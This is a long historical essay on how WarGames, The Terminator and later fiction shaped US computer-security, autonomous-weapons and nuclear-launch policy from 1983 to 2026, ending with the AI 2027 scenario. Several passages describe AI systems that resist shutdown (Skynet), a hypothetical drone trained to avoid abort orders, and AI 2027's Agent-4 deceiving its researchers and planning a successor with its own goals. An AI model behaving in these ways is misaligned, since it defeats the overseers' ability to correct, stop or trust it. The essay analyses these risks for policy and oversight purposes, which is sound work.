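The plot depends on both a stranger being able to get into the computer and the computer being able to fire missiles without a human. A fault or a badly chosen goal could still have started the war even if NORAD had secured the telephone line. If officers had stayed in the silos, Lightman could have caused a frightening false alarm, but the computer could not have launched anything by itself.

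The screenwriters, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, learned about each weakness from somebody inside the defence establishment. Their adviser on break-ins was Willis Ware, head of computer science at RAND. Fred Kaplan tells Ware's story in *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyber war. In an April 1967 conference paper, Ware warned that once many people could reach a computer from unprotected places, an intruder could get in at one point and move on from there. The Pentagon's research agency was about to build the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Its deputy director took the paper to the project's chief scientist, Lawrence Roberts, who begged him not to impose a security requirement. Roberts said it would be like telling the Wright brothers that their first aeroplane had to carry twenty passengers for fifty miles.

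About thirteen years later Lasker and Parkes asked Ware whether a teenager could plausibly reach NORAD's computer by telephone. Ware, who had helped design its software, said the computer was supposed to be closed to outside lines, but some officers left a port open so they could work from home at weekends, and anyone who dialled the right number could get in. Kaplan reports this conversation, and Lasker gives much the same account of it in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity Policies*.

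Lasker also remembers having a drink with General James Hartinger, the commander of NORAD, who loved the film's message about keeping people in the loop. Hartinger said that the Defense Department was always trying to get him to take people out to speed things up, that there had been false alarms, and that he slept well because he was in charge. Lasker told this story decades later and may have embellished it, but if his account is accurate, a serving commander was as worried about automation as Ware was about intruders.

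### Reagan's question

Ronald and Nancy Reagan watched the film at Camp David on Saturday 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. They had been regular guests of Lasker's parents in Hollywood, and Lasker told MEL Magazine that he had telephoned Nancy Reagan's office to arrange a screening.

Kaplan gives the best-known account of what followed. On Wednesday 8 June Reagan met members of Congress and senior officials, including General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Reagan put down his index cards, asked whether anyone had seen the film, and described the plot at length while some of the legislators tried not to smile. He asked Vessey, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey said he would look into it. His staff sent the question to Donald Latham, the Pentagon's link with the National Security Agency (NSA), where Latham had once worked. A week later Vessey told Reagan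 that the problem was "much worse than you think".

Records at the Reagan Library confirm parts of the story, which a radio interviewer told Kaplan on WRVO (2016) he had always thought apocryphal. *The Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1983), the White House's official log of his movements, lists "War Games" as the film for 4 June. It also lists a meeting with congressional leaders in the Cabinet Room on 8 June, about the recent economic summit at Williamsburg and the American position in arms talks. In a 2016 talk, published by the Council on Foreign Relations as *Dark Territory*, Kaplan said that the meeting was about the MX missile. The two accounts are similar, since missiles and arms talks were part of the same debate.

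The log records the subject of the meeting but not what anyone said. In a private *Diary Entry* covering the weekend of the screening, Reagan (1983) wrote about horse riding, a thunderstorm and a steak cooked on hot coals, but did not mention the film. That October, however, he wrote that *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, had "left me greatly depressed".

Lou Cannon's biography *President Reagan: The Role of a Lifetime* (1991) describes Reagan recounting the plot of *WarGames* to members of Congress, so support for that part of the story predates Kaplan's book. The question to Vessey and his reply depend much more on Kaplan. His New York Times article *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016) cites "interviews with participants and Reagan Library documents". These are respectable sources, but participants in a meeting don't usually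 remember exact words more than thirty years later.

Reagan's exact words matter because "something like this" could refer to either weakness in the plot. In the book, Kaplan follows the quotation with a second question, about whether someone could break into the military's most sensitive computers. He leaves that question outside the quotation marks, and it seems to be his explanation of what Reagan meant. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) puts the second question inside the quotation marks, attributing it to Reagan.

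Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was at the screening, remembers Nancy Reagan asking almost the same question as soon as the film ended. He told MEL Magazine that she was asking about the computer malfunction that nearly led to nuclear disaster. The president's doctor, who was thinking of a scene in which Lightman uses the ring-pull from a drinks can to get a free call from a payphone, answered that it could happen and that he had done it himself. If President Reagan also had the malfunction in mind on the Wednesday, Latham's answer about break-ins dealt with a different problem. The surviving evidence doesn't show which part of the film he meant, and he may have meant all of it, since he had just recounted the whole plot.

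### What the directive covers

Kaplan traces National Security Decision Directive 145, which Reagan signed on 17 September 1984, to Reagan's question and the fifteen months of memos and working groups that followed. An early draft, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), survives with a CIA cover note that gives a less dramatic origin and does not mention the film. According to the note, dated 7 September 1983, National Security Council official Ken de Graffenreid had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, and the NSA had prepared the draft. The CIA officer was concerned that the draft now covered computers as well as telephone and radio links, which greatly widened its scope, and he called the NSA's role controversial.

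Kaplan's account could still be right. The group first met less than three months after Vessey's reported answer, which fits his timing, and if the film had an influence, it would probably show in the addition of computers. But the NSA had its own reasons to want the change. Under its director Bobby Ray Inman, it had set up a Computer Security Center around the end of the Carter administration, before Reagan saw the film. Kaplan is also inconsistent about who wrote the directive. In the book he credits Latham, but in his talk at the Council on Foreign Relations he said that the NSA "basically wrote" it, which is closer to the CIA note. The film probably helped a project that parts of the government already wanted.

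The final text, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), is about espionage and describes electronic systems as highly susceptible to interception and unauthorised access. It states that foreign nations use the necessary technology extensively and that terrorists and criminals could use it too. The policy created a steering group of cabinet members and a committee under Latham's office. It also made the director of the NSA the "National Manager" for the security of these systems, who could examine government systems for weaknesses and approve security standards and equipment.

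Kaplan writes that Latham's language would have put every computer in America, including private ones, under the NSA. But the directive required only federal departments to comply. Companies were to be "encouraged, advised, and, where appropriate, assisted". Critics could still reasonably worry about what the NSA's encouragement would mean in practice.

The released text has no clause about a computer that makes its own decisions. The directive defines security as protection against exploitation through "interception, unauthorized electronic access, or related technical intelligence threats". A computer that launched missiles because of a fault, or because it had learned the wrong lesson from a war game, would fall outside that definition. The closest passage is a general remark that security matters to military readiness.

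Censors removed one passage, apparently paragraph 12, which could have covered nuclear launch but is unlikely to have done so. In an undated draft of the same policy, which the White House circulated under the final title and which has nearly the same structure, paragraph 12 concerns foreign governments buying or renting property from which they might eavesdrop. Reagan's other classified orders may have dealt with launch procedures, but this directive did not keep people in charge of the missiles. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised the screenwriters, told MEL Magazine that officials put more humans in the loop after Reagan saw the film, but neither the directive nor its drafts support his claim.

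Reagan was also pursuing a defence against nuclear missiles that would need much more automation. On the morning of 8 June, shortly before he is supposed to have questioned Vessey, a senator came to the Oval Office to urge faster work on laser defences. Reagan wrote in his diary that the senator made "a good case". Such a defence would have only minutes to respond, so computers would have to make many of the decisions. In 1985 the software engineer David Parnas resigned from a Pentagon advisory panel on the project's computing, arguing that nobody could ever trust the software because nobody could test it under real conditions.

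### Congress and the hackers

Congress approached the film as the directive's drafters had. Lawmakers watched clips of it at hearings on computer crime, according to New America, and a 1984 House committee report praised its realistic picture of what a personal computer could do by automatic dialling. In the summer of 1983 the press also reported that a group of young people from Milwaukee, known as the 414s after their area code, had broken into dozens of systems, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. One of them testified that September. Because lawmakers had this real example as well, it is hard to say how much the film influenced the resulting law.

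Congress passed the first federal law against hacking in October 1984 as part of a larger crime bill. It widened the law two years later in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which remains the main American statute on the subject. The act punishes anyone who knowingly accesses a computer without authorisation. It would have applied to Lightman, the teenage hacker in *WarGames*, but it did not address NORAD's decision in the film to give a computer control of the missiles.

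The legislators who opposed NSDD-145 were not worried about automation either. The directive had a favourable reception at first, and GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), testimony by Congress's auditors, called it a positive step. Then, in October 1986, NTISS's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986), issued under the directive, extended protection to government information that was not secret. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, objected to giving a foreign-intelligence agency that much influence at home.

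The resulting Computer Security Act of 1987 gave the National Bureau of Standards, part of the Commerce Department, responsibility for standards on unclassified federal computers and left the NSA in charge of classified ones. The GAO had told Congress in *The Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987) that the directive already addressed much of the bill's purpose, so the argument was largely about which agency should do the work. President George H. W. Bush issued a new directive, limited to national security systems, in July 1990 (Hansche, *Committee on National Security Systems*).

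MEL Magazine claims that privacy concerns stopped the directive's committee from forming. That looks wrong, since the bodies working under the directive were still issuing guidance in January 1987, including NTISS's *Advisory Memorandum on Office Automation Security Guideline* (1987). Kaplan argues that the division of labour failed. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the Commerce Department lacked the expertise for its share and the NSA preferred to exploit the security holes it found, so very little happened for about a decade.

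### Why officials believed the warning about intruders

In 1964, the Air Force responded to films about accidental war by denying that such things could happen. If Kaplan is right, the Pentagon responded in 1983 that the film had understated the problem. He attributes the difference to what American intelligence had been doing in the meantime.

By 1980, Kaplan writes, American spies had penetrated deep into the communications that Soviet commanders used to track aircraft, pass orders and decide whether to go to war. They could listen in, insert false information or shut links down. Reagan had been briefed on this work and was gripped by the idea that it might let the United States win a war. Meanwhile, the NSA's technicians discovered that President Carter's supposedly secure telephone calls travelled partly by microwave, which the Soviets could intercept. Some of the agency's analysts concluded,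 in Kaplan's words, that "Anything we're doing to them, they can do to us."

A senior intelligence source later told him that official scenarios for attacks on American networks all came from what the United States was doing to other countries. Analysts therefore knew that an intruder could have the capability, because they had it themselves. Everyone in Washington already believed that the Soviet Union had the intent, which completed most of a threat assessment, although the intruder in the film was a teenager.

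Kaplan's explanation is persuasive but incomplete, because the same experience did not convince everyone who had it. By his own account, many people at the NSA doubted that a country as technologically backward as the Soviet Union could copy their methods. Some managers also preferred to leave flaws in widely used equipment alone, since foreign targets used it too. Ware and Latham were unusual in having worked on both breaking into systems and protecting them.

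Senior officers had seen their own computers show attacks that weren't happening, so a lack of comparable experience does not fully explain why officials ignored the automated launch system in *WarGames*. The officers took these false alarms as proof that the existing safeguard worked, because people had caught the errors each time. American missiles still required an order from the president and crews to carry it out, so there was no machine like the film's for a directive to restrain.

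That defence of the official response is fair, but it doesn't address the pressure for speed that Hartinger reportedly described. A safeguard that depends on people having time to doubt a computer gets weaker as that time shrinks, even if nobody decides to remove the people. The United States first formally and publicly committed to keeping a human in nuclear launch decisions in 2022. In November 1984, two months after Reagan signed NSDD-145, Soviet engineers tested Perimeter by firing a command rocket that transmitted a launch order to a missile in its silo.

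## The Terminator and the rules on autonomous weapons, 1984–2026

James Cameron's *The Terminator* opened in October 1984, the month after Reagan signed NSDD-145. In the film, a soldier from the future describes Skynet, a defence computer that the American military had connected to everything and trusted to run it all. Skynet became intelligent, decided that all people, even those on its own side, were a threat, and started a nuclear war to exterminate them.

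In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), a company called Cyberdyne fits stealth bombers with its computers, and the bombers then fly uncrewed with a perfect record. The government then pays for Skynet, which goes online on 4 August 1997 and replaces humans in making strategic defence decisions. It learns quickly and becomes self-aware on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to switch it off, so it fires missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counter-attack will kill its enemies at home. In *Terminator 3* (2003), Skynet is a program spread over so many computers that nobody can switch it off.

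Skynet is a rogue AI in the strict sense, because it starts a war nobody authorised and resists its operators' attempt to stop it. The Terminators, by contrast, are autonomous weapons that follow their programming. Skynet sends them to kill particular people, but in the second film the human resistance reprograms one, and it guards a boy as doggedly as the earlier model hunted his mother. People who bring the films into defence debates often confuse rogue AI with autonomous weapons, and the rules that governments have since written deal almost entirely with the weapons.

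### What officials used the films for

Britain's armed forces have called their communications satellites Skynet since 1969, 15 years before The Terminator was released. In 2015 The Intercept published leaked documents about an NSA program, also called SKYNET, that searched Pakistani telephone records for people who moved around like al-Qaeda couriers. The program did not control any weapons.

Defence officials more often mentioned Skynet to deny that they were building it. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary from 2014 to 2017, wanted soldiers and machines to work in teams. He complained that audiences immediately thought of Skynet and the Terminator, when he was thinking of Iron Man, whose suit makes its wearer stronger.

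At the Brookings Institution in January 2016, General Paul Selva, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the world would face a "Terminator Conundrum" sooner rather than later. According to Garamone's *Vice Chairman*, the military's own report of the talk, he asked what happens when a machine that can kill runs on artificial intelligence, and "How are we going to know what is in that vehicle's mind?" His host pointed out that some sea mines already come close to being such machines. Selva replied that people still write a mine's code and specify when it may detonate.

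That reply answers only half of his question. A commander can settle who decides to use force by keeping that decision. Knowing how the vehicle will behave is harder, because nobody can predict a learning machine's behaviour from its code as reliably as they can predict a mine's behaviour.

In his later appearances, Selva mostly argued that humans should keep the decision to use force. He told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, in August 2016 that humans would always be part of warfighting, according to *US Won't Use 'Terminator' That Makes Lethal Decisions* (2016). The Christian Science Monitor's *Pentagon is worrying about Terminator coming true. Seriously* quotes him as wanting "a very bright line" against machines that absolve people of that decision. Laws might restrain these weapons, he said in the Washington Examiner's *‘Terminator conundrum’*,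 but "there will be violators". The Pentagon news service's report of the event, by Garamone (2016), was less reassuring than Selva and began by suggesting that the idea behind the films might not be so far-fetched.

In July 2017, during an exchange about keeping a human involved in decisions to kill, Selva told a Senate committee that the military should keep the ethical rules of war, or it might let loose robots "that we don't know how to control". IBTimes UK's *Sentient killer robots could go rogue, warns top US general* took this as a warning about rogue machines, and it does sound like one. Selva's remedy was to keep a human involved, but a person who approves each target doesn't necessarily learn how the machine will behave next.

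### The campaign against "killer robots"

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons expected that mentioning the Terminator would make them look silly, although a general could mention it and sound thoughtful. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, interviewed leading campaigners and attended their main events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). She had described some of her findings in Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014).

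Scientists began warning about autonomous weapons around 2007. A group of them asked established disarmament organisations for help, but the organisations refused because they feared people would dismiss the subject as science fiction. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots started in April 2013. By then journalists had been illustrating stories about military robots with Terminators for years, so the campaign adopted the mocking name "killer robots". Marc Garlasco, a veteran of earlier disarmament campaigns, thought it effective to deal with the science fiction first and then talk about the real world. In meetings with governments, the campaigners used the terms "fully autonomous weapons" and "meaningful human control". Their mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham.

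Carpenter was in Geneva in May 2014 when delegates from 87 countries discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations. She reports that only defenders of the weapons, and no campaigners, mentioned *RoboCop* or *The Terminator* on the floor. The defenders wanted to portray the campaign's case as hype. One expert, Nils Melzer, opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised an objective view that would not demonise anything.

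This is one observer's account of one meeting, and much of the other evidence comes from campaigners with an obvious interest in seeming sober. The campaigners were not quite as strict about films as Carpenter suggests. Her own bibliography lists a February 2014 post on the campaign's website called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages". In *Friday Nerd Blegging*, she also suggests that jokes about science fiction can ease arguments between people who see the stakes very differently. In her Good Authority article, Carpenter reports that her survey found neither having seen *The Terminator* nor the phrase "killer robots" made much difference to public opinion.

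The campaign said in its first press release that it was not talking about the Terminator, and its arguments were consistent with that. Campaigners asked whether a machine could tell a soldier from a civilian, and who would answer for its mistakes. Their opponents asked whether a machine might do better than a frightened nineteen-year-old. Both sides had good reasons not to bring up Skynet, so the main international debate about military AI largely left out loss of control. The debate also moved slowly, and by October 2016 governments had held three informal meetings of experts, according to *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* (Sauer, 2016).

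### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued its rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in November 2012, the same week that Human Rights Watch published its first report calling for a ban. The department revised the directive in January 2023 but kept its central requirement that the weapons be designed to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

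The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop (a person who approves each attack), although many people believe it does. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and against what to send a weapon that then picks its own targets. Selva's promises therefore went further than the policy. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Some are exempt, such as certain systems that defend bases and ships against fast attacks, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews in an urgent case.

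Suppose that a commander sends a drone to destroy enemy radars inside a marked area for one hour. The directive deals with the ways this might go wrong roughly as follows:

- The drone might mistake a civilian transmitter for a radar. Its developers must have tested it in realistic conditions, against an enemy who tries to fool it.
- The hour might run out, or the drone might drift out of the area. It must break off the attack or ask an operator before continuing.
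- The enemy might send it false commands. It needs protection against tampering and cyber attack.
- The operator might misunderstand what it is doing. Its controls must be readable to trained people, with clear procedures for turning functions on and off.

In each case the commander has delegated limited authority to the drone, and the directive is meant to keep the drone within those limits. The enemy was always a person, and even "loss of control" in the 2012 text meant losing control of a weapon "to unauthorized parties".

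Suppose the drone learned in training that it scores fewer points when an operator calls off an attack, and has started to avoid receiving those orders. (A US Air Force colonel told a similar story in 2023 and then withdrew it.) The directive's definition of failure covers this case because it includes any inability to perform as intended. The 2023 revision also added the department's ethical principles for AI, one of which is that people should be able to deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. A weapon that changes through learning must also be tested again. These provisions come closest to addressing a rogue AI.

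Testing and an off switch may not be enough. Testing works if the drone behaves in trials as it will in combat, and an off switch works if the drone does nothing to avoid it. A system with aims of its own could break both assumptions, and the directive has no separate procedure for checking whether a system has such aims. It also excludes AI for cyberspace operations, although most evidence of evasive behaviour so far comes from software agents.

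It would be unfair to blame the 2012 drafters for this, because the weapons they were considering were missiles and gun systems that followed fixed rules, and the failures they listed had already killed people. In 2003, for instance, American Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down two friendly aircraft.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) gave the defence secretary, whom the administration calls the Secretary of War, 90 days to issue a new version of Directive 3000.09, which the department must then review every year. By early December, there was no public sign that the department had met the 3 September deadline.

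The memorandum gives only a general purpose for the update, which is to adopt AI deliberately while respecting "the chain of command and operational authorities". Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, warned that it could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for a smaller change, an update to definitions that nobody can agree on.

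In one respect, the memorandum comes closer to the problem of rogue AI than the directive does. It requires all AI in national security work to be "steerable" and "controllable". Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, and controllability is the ability to monitor the system and take corrective action. A drone that avoided its operator's calls would meet neither requirement. The memorandum also instructs agencies to research these properties and develop standard methods for testing AI systems.

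But it is more specific about a different loss of control, and directs agencies to make sure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This is a reasonable demand, because the government doesn't want a supplier to switch off its equipment in a war. But it may also slow the correction of a dangerous model, because the developer is often the first to notice a problem.

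Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the department that month about the safety of autonomous weapons, asking how it would stop foreign adversaries from manipulating the weapons to kill civilians or friendly troops (Gallego, 2026). Existing policy already covers this kind of adversarial misuse in principle.

Meanwhile, the expansion of autonomous weapons has in public moved faster than the rules. On 30 September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says that the command was still a concept and that Hegseth's memo set up an office to plan a path to it by October 2027. On 2 December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm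 up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported new guidance meant to speed up that work.

### Who may decide on a nuclear launch

The rules on nuclear weapons address the films' scenario more directly. In *Terminator 2*, the disaster becomes possible when humans stop making strategic defence decisions, and governments have promised to keep humans making them.

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the American summary of the meeting, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first such statement by the two countries' leaders, but it is only one sentence in the summary and gives neither side a way to check on the other.

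American law on AI and nuclear weapons is also weaker than its reputation. In 2023 Senator Ed Markey and several members of the House proposed to forbid spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. Congress did not pass the bill and instead adopted a statement of policy in section 1638 of the defence act for the 2025 financial year. The section says that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action.

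The Biden administration had gone further in October 2024, when a framework published alongside its National Security Memorandum 25 barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decision. The word "informing" extended the rule from the launch itself to the warnings and advice that come before it. Trump's memorandum of June 2026 rescinded Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance", which appears to include that framework. It also ordered a classified annex and a new policy on AI in national security systems, so the ban may have returned in a form the public can't see. The statement of policy in the 2025 act remains.

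Congress was working on firmer rules that summer. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's 2027 defence bill that would keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). In July, the Arms Control Association reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) that the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a text with rules on AI and autonomous weapons.

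The text then stalled for reasons that had little to do with AI. A vote to begin debate failed on 14 July by 50 to 46, and the Democratic leader cited military action involving Iran and the size of the budget, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Eight days later, the House passed its own bill, which would create a programme to record and analyse AI incidents across the Defense Department. This would give threat analysts some data. In early October, National Law Review still treated the contents of the final act as undecided. Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include robust safeguards in it. The committee's rules have no legal force until both chambers agree on a bill and the president signs it.

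### Whether the fear comes from the cinema

Peter W. Singer, who has written about military robots since the 2000s, thinks much of this effort goes to the wrong problem. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (Singer, 2026) begins with a King's College London study in which language models turned to nuclear weapons 95% of the time in simulated international crises. Singer thinks the press seized on the result because it matched a story that films have told since *The Invisible Boy* in 1957. Defence agencies and foundations have paid for scores of similar studies. These simulations show what models do when they are given the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Singer thinks nobody will give them that decision.

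Singer has several reasons. There is no training data from nuclear wars, and an enemy could feed a machine false inputs. Political leaders don't like to give up power, least of all over the most important decision of their lives, and China reserves the launch order for one man. Armed forces also have little use for AI here. They want it for finding and hitting small, moving targets, whereas nuclear targets are mostly large and chosen in advance. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which was for nuclear decisions.

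The Chinese requests are Singer's best evidence because they show what a military tried to buy, though a secret nuclear project might not appear among published requests. His claim about films is weaker, but his other arguments don't depend on it. He gives no evidence that the people who fund or conduct this research got their concern from films, and Wiener had come to the same concern by 1960 from a checkers program. Even a concern that came from films could still be right.

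History only partly supports Singer's claim that Biden and Xi agreed so easily because they would never have considered handing over the decision. Soviet planners, who feared having no time to respond, considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter before rejecting it. Singer himself warns that new manoeuvring missiles could create the same pressure by cutting the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten.

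A leader can also keep the power to decide but lose control of the information behind the decision. With six minutes to decide, a president depends on what the warning system shows and which options the staff present, and AI may have shaped both. In 1979 officers caught the false alarm by checking other sensors directly, which gets harder if one system has already combined all the data. In *Terminator 3*, a reluctant general gives the order to let Skynet deal with a computer virus that is crippling military networks, but the virus is Skynet, so having a human in the loop makes no difference. Singer accepts that AI could mislead leaders and lists miscalculation among the real dangers, so here he disagrees with his opponents mainly about emphasis.

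The remaining objection is that Singer discusses only what leaders would choose to delegate, whereas a rogue AI takes control that nobody gave it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), published a month before his article, argues that weak oversight of a very powerful system could turn the system itself into a threat. To threaten nuclear weapons, an AI would have to break into or deceive a command network guarded more closely than almost any other, and no public evidence shows one doing so. For systems close to nuclear weapons, the federation recommends independent review, audit logs and tests of how people use the software, which would also help against the human errors Singer fears. The Future of Life Institute, which Singer names among the funders of research on AI and nuclear war, paid for the report.

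## Whether fiction helps or misleads threat assessment: practice and evidence since 2001

The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 reported in July 2004 that American agencies had failed in imagination, policy, capabilities and management. Its executive summary, which OnTheIssues reproduces in part, stated that "the most important failure was one of imagination". The finding gave officials a respectable reason to consult fiction writers.

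Some officials had considered the use of aircraft as weapons before the September 2001 attacks, according to *Foresight—and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report. In 1998 Richard Clarke, who ran counter-terrorism at the White House, held an exercise in which terrorists loaded a business jet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters, but they had no way to get the president's orders on what the pilots could do. In 1999 analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration considered a suicide hijacking and judged it unlikely, because it would give the hijackers no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners. Military planners suggested an exercise in which a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon, then dropped the idea, partly because it seemed too unrealistic.

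Clarke told the commission that he owed his awareness of the danger more to Tom Clancy's novels than to intelligence warnings, which counts in fiction's favour. But he also testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands of reports. Although he had thought of such an attack, he did not get the government to strengthen its defences against it.

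The commission wanted agencies to make imagination a matter of routine. It pointed to a method that analysts had developed after Pearl Harbor, which has four steps:

1. Think about how an enemy might launch a surprise attack.
2. Choose warning indicators for the most dangerous possibilities.
3. Collect intelligence on those indicators where feasible.
4. Adopt defences against the most dangerous possibilities, or at least arrange for an earlier warning.

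Nobody in government worked through these steps for hijacked aircraft. Terrorists learning to fly large jets would have been an obvious warning sign, but no agency had listed it as one, so the arrest of Zacarias Moussaoui at a Minnesota flight school in August 2001 had no effect on the warning system. The commission concluded that the agencies had "not really tried" the old methods, so the methods themselves had not failed.

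A novelist can help with the first of the four steps, but the other three need analysts, intelligence collectors and engineers. Novelists had been working on the first step for rogue AI since the nineteenth century, and hardly anyone had started on the second.

### Novelists as government advisers

One group of writers, SIGMA, had offered its services before the attacks. Arlan Andrews, an environmental engineer and science fiction writer, founded it in 1992 while working as a fellow in the White House science office, according to ASIS International's *The Future of Threat Predictions* (2008). He explains on SIGMA's website that he had heard more original ideas about the future on panels at science fiction conventions than in all the forecasting meetings he attended in Washington. Many members had doctorates in technical subjects, and some worked in the defence industry.

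The Department of Homeland Security invited the group to a conference in May 2007. Physics Today's *Science fiction writers bring creativity to DHS* (2007) describes the writers sitting apart from the contractors, with a business card that read "Science Fiction in the National Interest". They asked only for travel expenses. By 2009 there were about 40 of them, and they had also addressed meetings for the Army, the Air Force and NATO, according to a Washington Post report that Gizmodo quotes.

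SIGMA's method was little more than a panel discussion. Magnuson, in *Science fiction mavens offer far out homeland security advice*, called one session "rambling, sometimes strident", but also reported that the department's head of science, Jay Cohen, liked the group's unconventional thinking. The Lifeboat Foundation, a weak source, quotes a press report that describes two of the ideas, mobile phones that detect chemical weapons and brain scanners for sniffer dogs. It is unclear whether the department acted on any of them. They were gadgets for use against terrorists and did not concern machines escaping control.

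The US Army chose a more organised approach called threatcasting. In August 2016 the Army Cyber Institute at West Point and Arizona State University brought together 25 people from government, the military, universities and industry to imagine the digital threats of 2026, according to the institute's *Threatcasting Report and Lab Series Envision Threats and Solutions* (2017). Participants read research and expert opinion, along with a little science fiction, and describe a threat ten years ahead. They then work backwards to decide what people could do about it in the meantime, which brings the exercise closer to what the 9/11 Commission asked for.

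The workshop's report, *A Widening Attack Plain*, is about "diverse actors" who turn data and new technology into weapons. A second workshop, in May 2017, led to *The New Dogs of War* (Johnson, Vanatta and colleagues, 2017), which is about "weaponized artificial intelligence". Both reports frame the problem as adversarial misuse, and neither starts from rogue AI.

France went further and gave its writers a standing programme. In 2019 the defence ministry launched Red Team Défense and asked about ten science fiction authors and screenwriters to imagine conflicts that might threaten France between 2030 and 2060. *La Red Team Défense* (Roussié, Denis-Rémis and Colas, 2022), an account by people who worked on the programme, explains that the ministry looks that far ahead because weapons take a long time to design and military budgets run for years, so it has to act on predictions that often turn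 out wrong.

The writers worked with scientists from Université PSL in Paris, and a "Blue Team" from the Ministère des Armées gave a military view of their scenarios. The ministry kept some scenarios secret and published others in three books. *Red Team Défense* (Ministère des Armées, 2021) contains two stories, one about a society whose members have retreated into separate digital realities and the other about an arms race in very fast missiles. Université PSL describes the last two stories, one about a struggle over resources and power in space and the other about an army whose soldiers have brain implants that instantly give them new skills. None of these four stories is mainly about a rogue AI, although the writers were free to propose one and the subject was well known.

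The success of this kind of work is difficult to measure. If the ministry prepares for a scenario that never happens, the writers may have prevented it or may have been wrong. An official of the defence innovation agency told the Assemblée nationale that Covid-19 had resembled one of the Red Team's scenarios. That is not very impressive, because if a team writes enough stories, one will eventually resemble the news, and governments had listed pandemics among their main risks for years without help from novelists. *The French army's Red Team program*, a scholarly article, discusses whether such a paradoxical genre suits an organisation that values efficiency.

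*The Wrath of Khong*, Slaughter's paper on space policy for the US Air Force's Air University, is about right on the uses and limits of science fiction. Slaughter found that it helped people explore imaginary wars and find policies they might otherwise have missed. Unlike historical analogies, it did not help them evaluate the stakes of a decision or predict its chances of success.

### *AI 2027*

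*AI 2027*, the scenario that brought rogue AI to a vice-president's attention, came from outside government. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI the year before, published it online in April 2025 with co-authors Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. It describes the next few years almost month by month.

In the story, an American company called OpenBrain builds AI agents that speed up its own research. China steals one of the models, and both governments feel they are in a race. Each generation of agents helps build the next, until the company's researchers can no longer follow the work. In 2027 they find evidence that the latest system, Agent-4, has been lying to them and plans to build a successor that shares its goals instead of theirs. A small committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In one ending the committee keeps using it, and a few years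 later the AIs kill everyone with biological weapons. In the other the committee slows down and builds systems that people can check, which leaves a handful of people with enormous power.

Agent-4, in the scenario AI 2027, is a rogue AI in the strict sense, with a motive that analysts could look for. Its training rewarded success at tasks more strongly than honesty, so it learned to care about success and to fake honesty. AI 2027 draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people. Separate papers by the same team explain its assumptions about computing power, security and the speed of progress.

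Vice-President J. D. Vance said in a New York Times interview with Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read the scenario *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied that he didn't know, because China might not pause. The interview is good evidence that he read the scenario, but it doesn't show that he believed it or that it changed any policy. The race with China was already a familiar concern in Washington before *AI 2027* appeared.

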